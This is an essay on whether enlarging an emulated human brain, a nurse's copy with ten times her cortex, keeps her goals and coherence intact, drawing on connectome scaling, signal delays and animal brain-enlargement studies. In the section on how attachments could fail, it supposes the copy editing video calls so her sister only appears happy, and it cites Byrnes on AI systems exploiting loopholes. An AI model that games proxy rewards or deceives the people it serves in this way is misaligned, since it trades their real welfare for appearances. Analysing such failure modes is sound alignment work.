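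*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* notes that most callosal axons are similar in width across species, and only a few are much wider in larger brains. In *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates*, callosal axons were slightly wider in chimpanzees than in macaques, but no wider in humans than in chimpanzees, despite the much larger human brain.

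The fast fibres may be enough for tasks that need precise timing. Brain rhythms, which are regular waves of activity in groups of neurons, often have the same frequencies in small and large brains. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* attributes this partly to wider and better insulated axons.

### Evidence that connectivity holds up

A much broader survey seems to contradict the primate results. Assaf, Bouznach and colleagues (2020), in *Conservation of brain connectivity and wiring across the mammalian class*, mapped the brain connections of 123 mammal species and found that overall connectivity and wiring cost were the same across species. Species with fewer connections between the hemispheres had better connections within them. In Medical Xpress (2020), Assaf called this a universal law about how efficiently information travels through the network.

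Ardesch and colleagues counted the links within each hemisphere of the cortex in primates and measured the callosum separately, whereas Assaf and colleagues measured how well whole brains are connected. According to *A connectomics-based taxonomy of mammals*, which uses the same collection of scans, the maps divide every brain into 200 areas and include regions below the cortex. A network can lose direct links and remain efficient if the remaining ones are in the right places. Ardesch and colleagues see their results as complementing Assaf's, and suggest that larger primate brains maintain their balance between resource use and efficiency through greater specialisation within each hemisphere.

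The two teams' results are still in some tension, because Ardesch and colleagues found longer paths in larger primate brains. Primates may differ from mammals in general. Both teams also inferred fibres from how water moves through brain tissue, a method that can miss real connections and produce false ones. Ardesch and colleagues had only one brain for about half of their species.

Even if Assaf's law holds, it offers limited reassurance about a giant brain. Efficiency in these networks depends on how many steps a signal takes, but each step can take longer in a larger brain. The maps also divide every brain into 200 areas, so an area in a large brain contains far more tissue than one in a mouse, and the maps can't show how well the neurons inside it are connected. Finally, the largest brain scanned was about the size of a large human brain. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume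 across 103 mammalian species* gives the range as 0.08 to 1,597 cubic centimetres.

### Whales and elephants

Some animals have brains well beyond that range. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, and a sperm whale's about six times. These animals travel long distances, look after their young for years and recognise companions. If long delays and a relatively small callosum were enough to split a mind into competing agents, we would expect their behaviour to show it, such as a mother alternately protecting and abandoning her calf. Nobody has reported such behaviour as normal for either animal.

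The sperm whale is the best evidence in comparative anatomy that size alone doesn't destroy unity. Its brain is more than half the size of a human brain enlarged tenfold, at least by weight.

Brain weight may be the wrong measure. An elephant's cortex is larger than a human's but probably contains fewer neurons, so it is better evidence about the effects of long distances than about coordinating more cells. Whales and elephants also can't report whether they have lasting inner conflicts, and an animal with simple aims may need less coordination than a nurse who has to balance her sister's wishes against her own career.

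### What a computer changes

On a computer, the nurse's copy is not limited by a skull or a food supply, and its thin fibres need not carry signals more slowly than thick ones. Engineers choose the delay along each fibre in software, so they could enlarge her cortex and keep the delay across the corpus callosum at 25 milliseconds.

Setting the conduction delay to zero would alter her brain further, because it learned to work with its delays. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* suggests that long conduction times may be useful, and nobody knows which abilities depend on them.

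Connecting every neuron to every other is as impractical in software as in tissue. A cortex with 160 billion neurons has about 2.6 × 10²² possible connections, and storing one byte for each would take about 26 billion terabytes.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, also stays limited. Suppose the callosum has 200 million fibres, each fibre sends 5 signals a second, and the computer needs 4 bytes to record which fibre sent each signal. The two hemispheres then exchange 4 gigabytes a second at normal speed and 4 terabytes a second at a thousand times normal speed. If the callosum also grows with the cortex at the primate rate, the faster figure rises to about 30 terabytes a second. Hardware has to route each signal to the right place without long queues.

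Then there is the speed of the signals themselves. If a mind runs k times faster than a human brain, and its parts are a distance L apart on a link with signal speed v, then

delay in the mind's own time = k × L / v

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 million metres a second, so it crosses a machine room 100 metres wide in half a microsecond. Switches add delay, and the second row of the table assumes a total of 5 microseconds.

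| Distance between parts | Actual one-way delay | In the mind's own time, at normal speed | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres, fibre alone | 0.5 microseconds | 0.0005 milliseconds | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 100 metres, with switches | 5 microseconds | 0.005 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 5 seconds |
| 4,000 kilometres, fibre alone | 20 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |

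A signal takes 25 milliseconds to cross a human brain. A mind spread across the room and running at a thousand times normal speed has shorter delays, measured in its own time, than a brain does. It loses this advantage at 50,000 times normal speed if only the delay in the fibre is counted, and at 5,000 times if the switches are included. If the machines are on opposite sides of a continent, the mind can barely run faster than a person before its delays exceed a brain's.

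The earlier case for uniform acceleration depends on every delay shrinking by the same factor as everything else. Engineers can preserve that condition by making each part of the simulation wait for the signals it needs. The copy then goes through the same states as before, but more slowly. To limit the slowdown, they would also have to keep closely connected neurons on the same machine or on neighbouring ones. Even without switches, a connection with a delay of 1 millisecond would limit the whole mind to 2,000 times normal speed if it were stretched across the room.

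Distance therefore limits how fast a faithful copy can run, but it needn't divide her. The danger is that someone might gain speed by running each hemisphere without waiting for the other's signals. At a million times normal speed, each hemisphere would go through half a second of thought before a signal from the other arrived, about twenty times the delay in the nurse's own brain. The hemispheres could act on outdated information about each other, and we can't tell from any living brain whether they would still agree on what to do.

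### Brains that had time to adjust

The trends in white matter and axon width come from species whose brains grew larger over millions of years, so the wiring could change along with the cortex. Ardesch and colleagues caution against interpreting any one of these trends alone, because the parts of a brain develop together. A whale calf also learns to use its large brain from birth, whereas the nurse's copy learned everything she knows with a smaller one.

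If engineers enlarged only her cortex, multiplying its surface by ten and leaving the callosum alone, each square centimetre of callosum would have to serve 2,110 square centimetres of cortex, about eight times what the primate trend predicts. They could add callosal fibres to match the trend, but it predicts only the total callosal area, not which neurons the new fibres should join. Measurements of white matter also don't show whether a hypothalamus and brainstem of the original size could still steer so much cortex.

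## Whether the systems that set goals keep pace with a larger cortex

The engineers who gave the nurse's copy ten times the cortex left her hypothalamus and brainstem unchanged. The copy has the same inborn drives as before, but they now have to guide a mind with a far richer picture of the world. The nurse had a few ideas about what makes her sister happy. The copy may have hundreds, but her steering subsystem still responds to fairly simple things such as a smile, a sob or a touch. Pessimists worry that such simple signals can't determine which of those ideas the copy will care about.

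### More copies, or new kinds of cell

Data from mouse brains give some support to the idea that the two subsystems grow in different ways. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) draws on recent atlases that sort neurons into types by which genes are active in each cell. Neuron types are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat a small number of types.

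For each region, Chen and Macosko compare the number of neurons, N, with the number of cell types, T. They describe the relationship as a power law, like the one between white and grey matter:

T = a·N^b

The exponent b is low in the learning regions and high in the steering regions. To use invented values, if b is 0.1, a region with ten times as many neurons has only 1.26 times as many neuron types. If b is 1.1, it has 12.6 times as many types, so each type has fewer neurons on average.

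Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to what the regions do. A learning method that works for faces also works for music, so a brain can learn more just by adding copies of the same circuit. Each inborn reaction, however, needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to work in the right order and in time with the breath, and it is one of hundreds of such patterns.

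If they are right, enlarging the copy's cortex repeats what evolution did to produce the human cortex but doesn't add any drives. Enlarging her hypothalamus by the same factor wouldn't add any either. Ten times as many hunger neurons would make the hunger signal more reliable, but they would still signal hunger. Adding a new drive requires new circuits that somebody has to design.

The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Its fit compares regions within the mouse brain, not small brains with large ones, and it doesn't test an enlarged brain. Counting cell types is also an imperfect way to count drives, since many brainstem cells control functions such as breathing. The preprint isn't independent support for the division into two subsystems either, because Chen and Macosko credit that idea to Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who also helped them while they were writing.

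A larger learner doesn't always need more elaborate goals. The chess program AlphaZero, which Chen and Macosko use as an example, gets a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The same reward would suit a program ten times as large, because winning is what its makers want. Human drives often reward stand-ins instead, such as sweetness in place of nourishment. A cleverer mind can find ways to get more of these stand-ins without the things they stand for, so old drives seem most likely to fail when they reward stand-ins.

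### What grows in a larger brain

The steering subsystem is already a small part of the brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, including 16 billion in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum. That leaves about one billion for everything else, including the striatum and thalamus as well as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The nurse has about 16 cortical neurons for each of these remaining neurons, and the copy has about 160.

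Brain proportions vary widely among animals whose drives work well. The part of the forebrain that contains the cortex and striatum makes up about 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's and 87 per cent of a human's. A small steering subsystem can evidently guide a much larger learning system, at least when the two evolve together.

Brain size also varies almost twofold among typically developing people. *Normative brain size variation and brain shape diversity in humans* (Reardon, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2018) measured the area around some 80,000 points on the cortex in 2,904 scans of people aged 5 to 25. In larger brains, association cortex, which combines information from other regions, took up a larger share of the surface. Limbic cortex, which helps with emotion and memory, took up a smaller share, although its area still increased. Another 1,113 scans showed a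 similar pattern. The study did not measure the hypothalamus or brainstem, so its results don't show whether the drives themselves fall behind.

Human evolution followed much the same pattern. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* compares 30 humans with 29 chimpanzees and reports that one frontal region is four times as large in humans, while the regions for movement and touch are only 1.2 to 1.4 times as large.

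Some deeper structures are larger in humans than the size of our hemispheres would predict. In *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures*, Barger, Hanson and colleagues (2014) used apes to predict how large these structures would be in an ape with human-sized hemispheres. The human hippocampus was twice the predicted size. The amygdala, which plays a large part in fear, was close to its predicted size overall, but its parts were not. The lateral nucleus, which takes in signals from the cortex, was about 1.6 times the predicted size. The central nucleus, which sends signals on to the hypothalamus and brainstem, was about a quarter of the predicted size and no larger than an average chimpanzee's.

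One might expect this if a growing range of learned situations triggers much the same old reactions. But these figures come from a single human brain. When Barger and colleagues compared humans with monkeys as well as apes, the group of nuclei that includes the central nucleus was about as large as predicted.

The comparison also yields exponents, which give a rough idea of how each structure would grow if the hemispheres grew tenfold.

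| Structure | Growth predicted from apes | Growth predicted from monkeys and apes |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | 6.0 times | 4.9 times |
| Hippocampus | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |
| Striatum | 5.5 times | 8.1 times |
| Dorsal frontal cortex | 15 times | no estimate |

The estimates for the hippocampus differ by a factor of more than two, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But in every estimate, the amygdala, hippocampus and striatum grow more slowly than the hemispheres as a whole. The nurse's copy is more extreme than any of these, because the engineers enlarged none of her deeper structures.

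### One dopamine neuron and a million synapses

The dopamine neurons that supply the striatum have fallen further behind. Bolam and Pissadaki (2012), in *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed*, report that the human striatum is about 300 times the size of a rat's but is supplied by only 32 times as many dopamine neurons, so each neuron serves about ten times as much tissue. If human dopamine fibres are as dense as a rat's, one neuron forms between 1 and 2.4 million synapses, and its branches total about 4.5 metres in length.

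Bolam and Pissadaki suggest that dopamine neurons die in Parkinson's disease largely because they need so much energy. A simulated neuron has no metabolism, so the copy wouldn't have that problem. But if the engineers also enlarged her striatum tenfold to handle the signals from the new cortex, and left the dopamine neurons unchanged, each of those neurons would serve 10 to 24 million synapses.

Whether this matters for her motives depends on what information dopamine carries. If it carries a single number, as in the formula for the reward prediction error, extra synapses can all use the same signal. If different dopamine neurons carry different signals, each signal has to guide learning in more of the brain as the brain grows. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which connect to different compartments of the region where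 it learns associations. Engineers could give the copy more dopamine neurons, but they would have to decide what the new ones should respond to.

### A human mixture of chemicals

Evolution seems to have changed the chemistry of human motivation as well as the size of the cortex. In *A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids*, Mary Ann Raghanti and colleagues (2018) found that the human striatum has more dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptide Y than that of other primates, and less acetylcholine. They argue that this mixture makes people more sensitive to social cues, and so promotes conformity, empathy and altruism. Kent State University's *Dramatic Change in Brain Chemistry May Have Initiated Human Evolution* describes dopamine and acetylcholine levels as essentially reversed in humans. According to Scientific American, the samples came from humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, baboons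 and monkeys that had died of natural causes. The study could therefore measure how much of each chemical the tissue contained, but not whether the extra dopamine was released steadily (tonic) or in bursts (phasic).

Hirter, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *The Nucleus Accumbens and Ventral Pallidum Exhibit Greater Dopaminergic Innervation in Humans*, also report denser dopamine fibres in two reward regions in humans than in apes or monkeys. The review *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that the human prefrontal cortex receives more dopamine input than that of chimpanzees or macaques. However, Raghanti, Edler and colleagues (2014) found in *Humans and great apes share increased neocortical neuropeptide Y innervation* that the increase in neuropeptide Y in the human neocortex also occurs in great apes.

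The 2018 study places the first version of the human chemical mixture in early hominids, whose brains were still about as large as an ape's. The chemistry may have started to change before most of the growth, and for other reasons. If so, the change is not good evidence that evolution had to retune the drives as the brain grew, or that engineers will have to do the same.

The results are more useful as a warning against changing one chemical at a time. Dopamine and serotonin rose together in the human lineage, but the engineers raised only the copy's dopamine. If that combination supports empathy, raising dopamine alone may have weakened her concern for her sister, even though the engineers didn't change her cortex.

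### How a simple signal could attach to a learned idea

These measurements don't explain how an inborn signal could make someone care about another person's feelings, though Byrnes has proposed a mechanism. Asterisk illustrates the problem with the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. The scientist's steering subsystem helps produce the shame, but it has no concept of a scientist. His genes couldn't specify in advance which neurons in the learning subsystem would come to represent such concepts.

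Byrnes thinks circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect learned ideas to the steering subsystem. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying, goosebumps or running away. It begins with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem, keeps the inputs that improve its prediction and weakens the rest. Eventually, a learned idea can produce the prediction by itself, and the steering subsystem responds to the prediction. He suspects there are hundreds or thousands of these circuits, mainly in and around the striatum.

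A simplified learning rule, which is not Byrnes's own, shows how this could work:

p = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

new wᵢ = wᵢ + α(s − p)cᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 when an idea is active and 0 when it isn't, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, p is the predicted reaction, s is the actual reaction and α is the learning rate. Suppose the nurse, as a child, felt a warm glow (s = 1) whenever her sister smiled. Two ideas were active each time, "she looks happy" and "she is happy". Both connections started at 0 and grew equally until the prediction reached 1, so each ended at 0.5. Years later, a letter with good news from her sister activates only the idea that she is happy, and the nurse still feels half the glow. If the steering subsystem uses the prediction when it has no evidence of its own, the attachment needn't fade between visits.

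Some parts of the proposal have experimental support. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in rats by tickling them, and babies laugh at tickling long before they understand jokes. In young songbirds, some dopamine neurons respond to how well a note matches the bird's memory of an adult's song, so a reward signal can depend on something the bird has learned. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus produced shame, despair or extreme generosity. None of this shows that Thought Assessors exist, and Asterisk grants that Byrnes has not fully worked out their biology.

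Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that even a desire for justice must ultimately come from the hypothalamus and brainstem. He points out that if programmers gave the game-playing program MuZero a reward that was always zero, it would act at random forever and never begin to fight for justice. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably disagree with him, because they think the cortex has inborn modules. If they are right, some of the machinery behind human motives may be in the cortex and would be enlarged along with it.

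### How the attachment could fail

The nurse's two connections became equally strong because looking happy and being happy always went together. Suppose the enlarged copy learns to edit her sister's video calls so that the sister always appears to smile. The edited smile produces the full inborn reaction (s = 1), but the copy knows that her sister isn't happy, so only "she looks happy" is active. The prediction is 0.5, the error is 0.5, and the connection from "she looks happy" grows. If edited and genuine smiles keep alternating, that connection settles at 1 and the one from "she is happy" settles at 0. The copy then cares only about whether her sister looks happy.

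The nurse could have had the same idea, but a more capable mind will find more such shortcuts and use them better. Byrnes's *New version* similarly argues that, for AI systems in general, no principled line separates a clever, unexpected solution from one that exploits a loophole, so a system that can find the first kind can also find the second.

A larger cortex could also weaken the attachment without any shortcut. The connections run from particular neurons, and the copy may come to represent her sister with new neurons. Under the rule above, a new idea gains no strength while the old one predicts the reaction perfectly, because the error is zero. If the old idea then falls out of use, the copy would have to relearn the attachment from later meetings with her sister. A real brain may transfer attachments more smoothly, but nobody has observed this after a tenfold enlargement.

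The copy's contact with reality may also be at risk. According to Chen and Macosko, the genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder lies mostly in the main neurons of the cortex and striatum, while the standard drugs act largely on dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline. They suspect that these illnesses arise where the two subsystems meet. The engineers altered both subsystems when they multiplied the copy's cortical neurons and raised her dopamine.

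### Old drives in very different minds

Human history is the best argument that these systems can keep pace. Inborn drives can't have changed much in the past few thousand years, yet they guide foragers, monks and software engineers. For example, a scientist can feel shame about their scientific reputation because of a drive much older than science, and no engineer had to link the two.

The same thing happens within a single life. An adult has largely the same drives she had at five, apart from changes such as those at puberty, but she understands far more. She learns that her sister is made of cells and that hormones influence affection, and she usually still loves her. Most people would also hate the idea of the edited video calls. Human drives must therefore include something that the simple rule leaves out, perhaps a dislike of being deceived or a pleasure in being understood, which keeps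 people concerned with the person rather than the smile.

This is good evidence that fixed drives can cope with new ideas, but much weaker evidence about a larger brain, because foragers and software engineers have brains of about the same size. They also grow up among people who notice when they behave badly, whereas the copy may have no equals to correct her. And human drives go wrong when people gain new powers, as they have with refined sugar, addictive drugs and social media. It took whole societies to invent these, but a much larger mind might invent its own temptations within a few weeks.

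### Telling the two views apart

Engineers could test these views by making copies of the nurse with the same drives but 1, 2, 4 and 10 times her cortex, and giving them all the same experience. Each copy could then choose between making her sister happy and just making her sister look happy, which would always be easier. The engineers would have to judge the copies by their behavior rather than by what they said. If the attachment fails as ability grows, the larger copies should spend a larger share of their effort on making the sister look happy. If the old drives are good enough, that share should stay level or fall as the cortex gets larger.

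Anatomists could get a weaker answer much sooner by counting cell types in the hypothalamus of several primates that live in similar ways but differ in cortex size. If the number of types rises with cortex size, a larger learner may need more drives. If it stays the same, evolution has enlarged the learner without adding drives. Chen and Macosko note that the midbrain has gained new cell types even in recent evolutionary time, but it's unclear whether a growing cortex was the reason.

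## Animals and people with enlarged or disproportionate brains

Biologists can enlarge an animal's brain within a few generations, by selective breeding or by changing a gene, and then compare the animal with close relatives. The enlargements are tiny compared with what the engineers did to the nurse's copy, but some of these experiments recorded temperament as well as learning.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

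Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies for brain weight relative to body length, starting with three separate populations of 75 pairs. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so each pair first produced at least two broods. The team then ranked the pairs by how much heavier or lighter the parents' brains were than their body length predicted. The offspring of the top and bottom quarters became the parents of the next generation, according to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*. Each population therefore produced a large-brained line and a small-brained line, and an effect that appears in all three populations is unlikely to be due to chance differences among the founding fish.

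The two kinds of fish differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size after two generations. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation they differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and by 11.9 per cent in number of neurons.

Large-brained female fish did better at a task that involved learning about numbers. In Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), *A larger brain confers a benefit*, large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. Healy and Rowe questioned whether the result in females showed that larger brains learn better, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. A later study, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, gave that idea less support. It tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice keeps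 switching, so the fish must repeatedly give up what they have just learned. The large-brained fish did not approach this task differently.

The results on temperament are more relevant to the nurse's copy. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) put 72 guppies, one at a time, into a bare white arena. A frightened guppy tends to race around the wall, but the large-brained fish slowed down sooner and began to wander. Large-brained females also spent more time in the exposed centre, although brain size made no difference to this in males. When the researchers confined other fish in brightly lit beakers for half an hour, the large-brained ones released less of the stress hormone cortisol, though resting levels were similar. Swimming ability did not depend on brain size, so it can't explain the difference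 in the arena.

Large-brained guppies ate an unfamiliar food less often than small-brained ones, which is surprising if larger brains make fish more flexible. For seven days, Kotrschal and colleagues offered 48 guppies a new kind of pellet that sank to the bottom of the tank. Their statistical model implies that a typical small-brained female ate from it about 90 per cent of the time, and a typical large-brained female about 78 per cent. For males the figures are 42 and 22 per cent. The researchers think the large-brained fish had formed a stronger habit of feeding near the surface. A weaker appetite could also explain the result, but Kotrschal (2015) found no difference in propensity to feed between the large-brained and small-brained lines.

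The large-brained fish had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring. The females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. A software brain has no gut, so the nurse's copy would avoid these drawbacks of a larger brain, but a change in temperament might carry over.

### Why the large-brained fish were calmer

Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that a fish with a larger brain works out sooner that a strange place is safe, or copes better if it isn't. If so, its inborn fear may be unchanged, and the fish has better information about when to be afraid. The nurse's copy might become calmer for the same reason, without any change in what she cares about.

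However, breeding for brain size also selects for the other effects of the genes responsible. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* traces the difference in size to the activity of a gene that also helps blood vessels grow. The large-brained males also had more pronounced sexual traits, which better thinking would not explain. The same genes may have altered the stress response directly.

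Cause and effect could even run the other way. *Differences in interactions between brain regions across personality types while learning* describes zebrafish bred for boldness or shyness. The bold fish learn faster when a reward is involved, and the shy fish learn faster when fear is involved. So a guppy's calmness might be part of the reason it does well in a maze.

Other guppies were bred for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which in mammals includes the cortex. They are a better model of the nurse's copy. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* found no change in how these fish move in a group, and cites earlier results in which their boldness was also unchanged. Enlarging mainly the front of the brain may therefore affect temperament less than enlarging the whole brain.

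The anthropologist Leslie Aiello helped develop the theory that large brains evolve at the expense of the gut. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she said she was wary of extending the conclusions beyond guppies and wanted to see similar experiments in mammals such as mice.

### Mice with a human gene

Nobody seems to have repeated the breeding experiment in mice, but geneticists have enlarged the mouse neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in mammals. They used ARHGAP11B, a human-only gene that makes the developing brain produce more of the cells that give rise to neurons. Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues reported in *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex expansion* (2021) that the extra size and neurons lasted into adulthood.

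Xing's institute describes one of the tests in *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*. The mice lived in a cage with water bottles in its corners, and the researchers limited them to one corner, which changed every day. Mice with the human gene made fewer mistakes finding the water. They also spent longer in the brightly lit centre of an open arena, which suggests they were less anxious.

Mouse Genome Informatics, a genetics database, lists the other results. The mice learned an ordinary maze no better than normal mice, and their memory of a place where they had received a shock was equally good. Social preference, impulsive and compulsive behaviour, competition for dominance and responses to pain were normal. These tests are the broadest check of motivation in any of these animal experiments, and anxiety is the only listed motive that changed. Such tests can miss small differences, and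 mice don't have long-term plans that researchers could compare before and after.

According to the paper's methods section, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in 2021, the new gene replaced one of the mice's two copies of a related gene. Either gaining the new gene or losing a copy of the related one could have made the mice calmer.

Heide, Huttner and colleagues (2020) put the gene ARHGAP11B into marmosets, a kind of small monkey. The gene enlarged the neocortex and made it fold. But they studied fetuses, so the experiment provides no evidence about behaviour.

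### Improving memory without enlarging the brain

In other experiments, animals learn better although their brains stay about the same size. In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (1999), Tang and colleagues gave mice extra NR2B in the forebrain. NR2B is a component of the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps strengthen the connection between two neurons when both are active together. The mice did better on several tests of learning and memory. Wang, Cui and colleagues obtained a similar improvement in rats in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (2009).

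Wei and colleagues found in 2001 that the mice with extra NR2B, which had better memories, reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly than other mice to persistent pain. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that these mice were more sensitive to touch than normal mice one and three days after an injection that caused inflammation. The extra NR2B was also present in two areas of the cortex that process pain, where it may have caused the mice to learn the pain too well.

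A change to the learning subsystem was enough to give an inborn signal a stronger and longer-lasting effect, even though nobody had altered the circuits that produce an inborn reaction to injury. The nurse's copy could have a similar problem if engineers improved memory throughout her cortex, since grief or resentment might fade more slowly.

*Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* describes mice that make extra AC1, an enzyme. They recognised objects better but took longer to stop fearing a place after it had become safe. Blocking another enzyme, calcineurin, also strengthened memories of fear and made them harder to unlearn. A mind that stays afraid after the danger has passed does worse on the test of contact with reality.

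### Mice with human glial cells

Glia are brain cells that support neurons and influence their connections. In 2013, Han and colleagues injected the forebrains of newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia. The mice had weakened immune systems, so they didn't reject the cells. According to *Human astrocytes*, the cells spread through the cortex and hippocampus and became astrocytes, a type of glia, with the large size and complex shape typical of human astrocytes. *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* reports that connections between neurons became stronger and the mice learned better.

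Those results concern learning and the strength of connections, so they don't show whether the mice wanted anything different. A later paper, *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, came slightly closer to measuring motivation. It used the forced swim test, which measures how long a mouse floats motionless in water instead of struggling. Male mice with human glia spent less time floating. Researchers disagree about whether floating reflects despair or a sensible way to save energy, and the paper urges caution about such a complex model.

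### Autism and overgrowth in people

Researchers can ask people with growth conditions about their motives directly. A minority of autistic children, perhaps one in seven boys, have brains that are unusually large for their height. In 2011, Eric Courchesne and colleagues studied the brains of thirteen boys who had died, seven of them autistic. The autistic boys had 67 per cent more neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning. That is a much larger difference than in the guppies, although thirteen brains are too few to show how common it is.

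Autistic people often have intense interests and find some social situations tiring or confusing. Some psychologists conclude that autistic people are less motivated by other people's company, but many autistic adults dispute this and say they want friends. Either way, autism does not make a person's psychology less coherent. For example, someone who has studied railway timetables for thirty years has held to a goal more firmly than most people do.

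It's doubtful that brain size causes these differences. Most autistic people have brains of ordinary size, and most people with large brains aren't autistic. The extra neurons might make it harder for distant regions to work together, but the genes that produce them could also affect how neurons connect. (Whether autism is linked to higher intelligence in the population is a separate question.)

The gene PTEN shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. It normally restrains cell growth. Most people with one faulty copy have large heads, and many, though far from all, are autistic. In 2006, Chang-Hyuk Kwon and colleagues deleted the gene from some neurons in the cortex and hippocampus of mice after those neurons had stopped dividing. The neurons swelled and grew too many connections, and the mice became less interested in other mice.

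Rapamycin, a drug that blocks the growth signals that PTEN restrains, later reduced both the overgrowth and some of the unusual behaviour. Because the drug also acts on the signals inside each neuron, this result doesn't show whether the behaviour came from the brain's size or from the altered signals. The comparison with the nurse's copy is also limited, because the mice had bigger neurons and she has more of them.

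### Williams syndrome and the friendly brain

People with Williams syndrome are missing a stretch of about 26 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. Their brains are smaller than average, with the brainstem and the back of the cortex reduced more than the frontal areas. Many are strikingly sociable and will approach strangers as if they were old friends. They also tend to have learning difficulties, and many have strong anxieties about things other than people.

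The pessimists blame these changed proportions. A brain with large frontal areas and a small brainstem does resemble that of the nurse's copy, which has an enlarged cortex and an unchanged steering subsystem. But it isn't clear how these proportions should affect behavior. The frontal areas help people restrain impulses, so one might equally expect relatively large ones to make someone more reserved with strangers.

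A genetic explanation fits the evidence better. People with an extra copy of the same stretch of chromosome 7 often have severe social anxiety, roughly the reverse of Williams syndrome. One gene in that stretch, GTF2I, seems especially important. In 2019, Boaz Barak and colleagues deleted the mouse version from certain neurons in the forebrain, and the mice became unusually sociable. Their nerve fibres also had less insulation. A drug that promotes insulation made their social behaviour more normal, probably without changing the relative sizes of brain regions.

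Learning probably matters too. Infants with Williams syndrome gaze at faces for a long time. Adults tend to smile at a baby who stares at them, so company may become more rewarding as these children grow up. In 2007, Carol Zitzer-Comfort and colleagues compared how parents in the United States and Japan rated their children's sociability. In both countries, children with the syndrome were rated more sociable than other children, but Japanese children with the syndrome were rated about the same as American children without it. Culture seems to affect how strongly this sociability shows, but it can't easily explain why the trait appears in both countries.

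These explanations are compatible, since a missing gene could change both the brain's proportions and what a child finds rewarding. But there is little evidence that the proportions alone cause the sociability. A fair test would need people who have the same brain proportions but aren't missing any of those genes. Engineers could run that test on an emulation by shrinking the brainstem and the back of the cortex and changing nothing else.

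Williams syndrome shows that a person can have a strong social drive and still be psychologically coherent. People with the syndrome keep their attachments and act as one agent, although their trust in strangers can put them in danger. If the nurse's copy became this friendly, the copy might still be coherent, but the nurse, who dislikes her landlord, might not approve of the change.

### Enlarging a brain that has already learned

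None of these brains is nearly as enlarged as the copy's. The fifth-generation guppies differed by a factor of 1.154, and a tenfold enlargement would take about sixteen successive steps of that size (1.154¹⁶ ≈ 10). If each step made the animal slightly calmer and more attached to its habits, the total effect could be large. It could also level off after two or three steps, and no experiment has gone far enough to tell.

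When a brain gains extra neurons may matter as much as how large it becomes. The guppies and the ARHGAP11B mice, like a whale calf, had their extra neurons before they had learned much about the world, but the nurse's copy has to fit hers into a brain that already holds a lifetime of memories.

Kwon's mice are a partial exception, because their neurons began to overgrow after they had formed, and the mice became less interested in other mice. But the mice were still young, and the overgrowth was a fault in the cells, so careful engineers might be able to enlarge a brain without the same loss of social interest.

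The closest evidence about adding neurons to an adult comes from mice without nestin, a protein found in brain stem cells. *Nestin Null Mice Show Improved Reversal Place Learning* reports that these mice produce more new neurons than usual in the adult hippocampus, which helps form memories. They adapted better than normal mice when the location of their water changed, but they also forgot familiar objects sooner. The new neurons may help to clear away old associations. This is useful when the water has moved, but it would be worrying if it also weakened a person's attachment to a sister. However, the lack of nestin may have other effects, and the hippocampus is unusual in adding neurons during adult life, so the cortex might respond differently to new neurons.

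Engineers could avoid the problem by giving the larger cortex to an infant mind and letting it grow up. The animal experiments offer modest support, since the guppies and mice with brains enlarged from the start behaved fairly normally. But the result would be a new person with her own childhood and attachments, so this approach wouldn't preserve the nurse's goals.

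## Population studies of intelligence and mental illness

People naturally differ in how well they learn and reason, and armies, schools and hospitals have kept records on millions of them. If greater ability tended to destabilise a mind, the most intelligent people should have higher rates of mental illness than everyone else.

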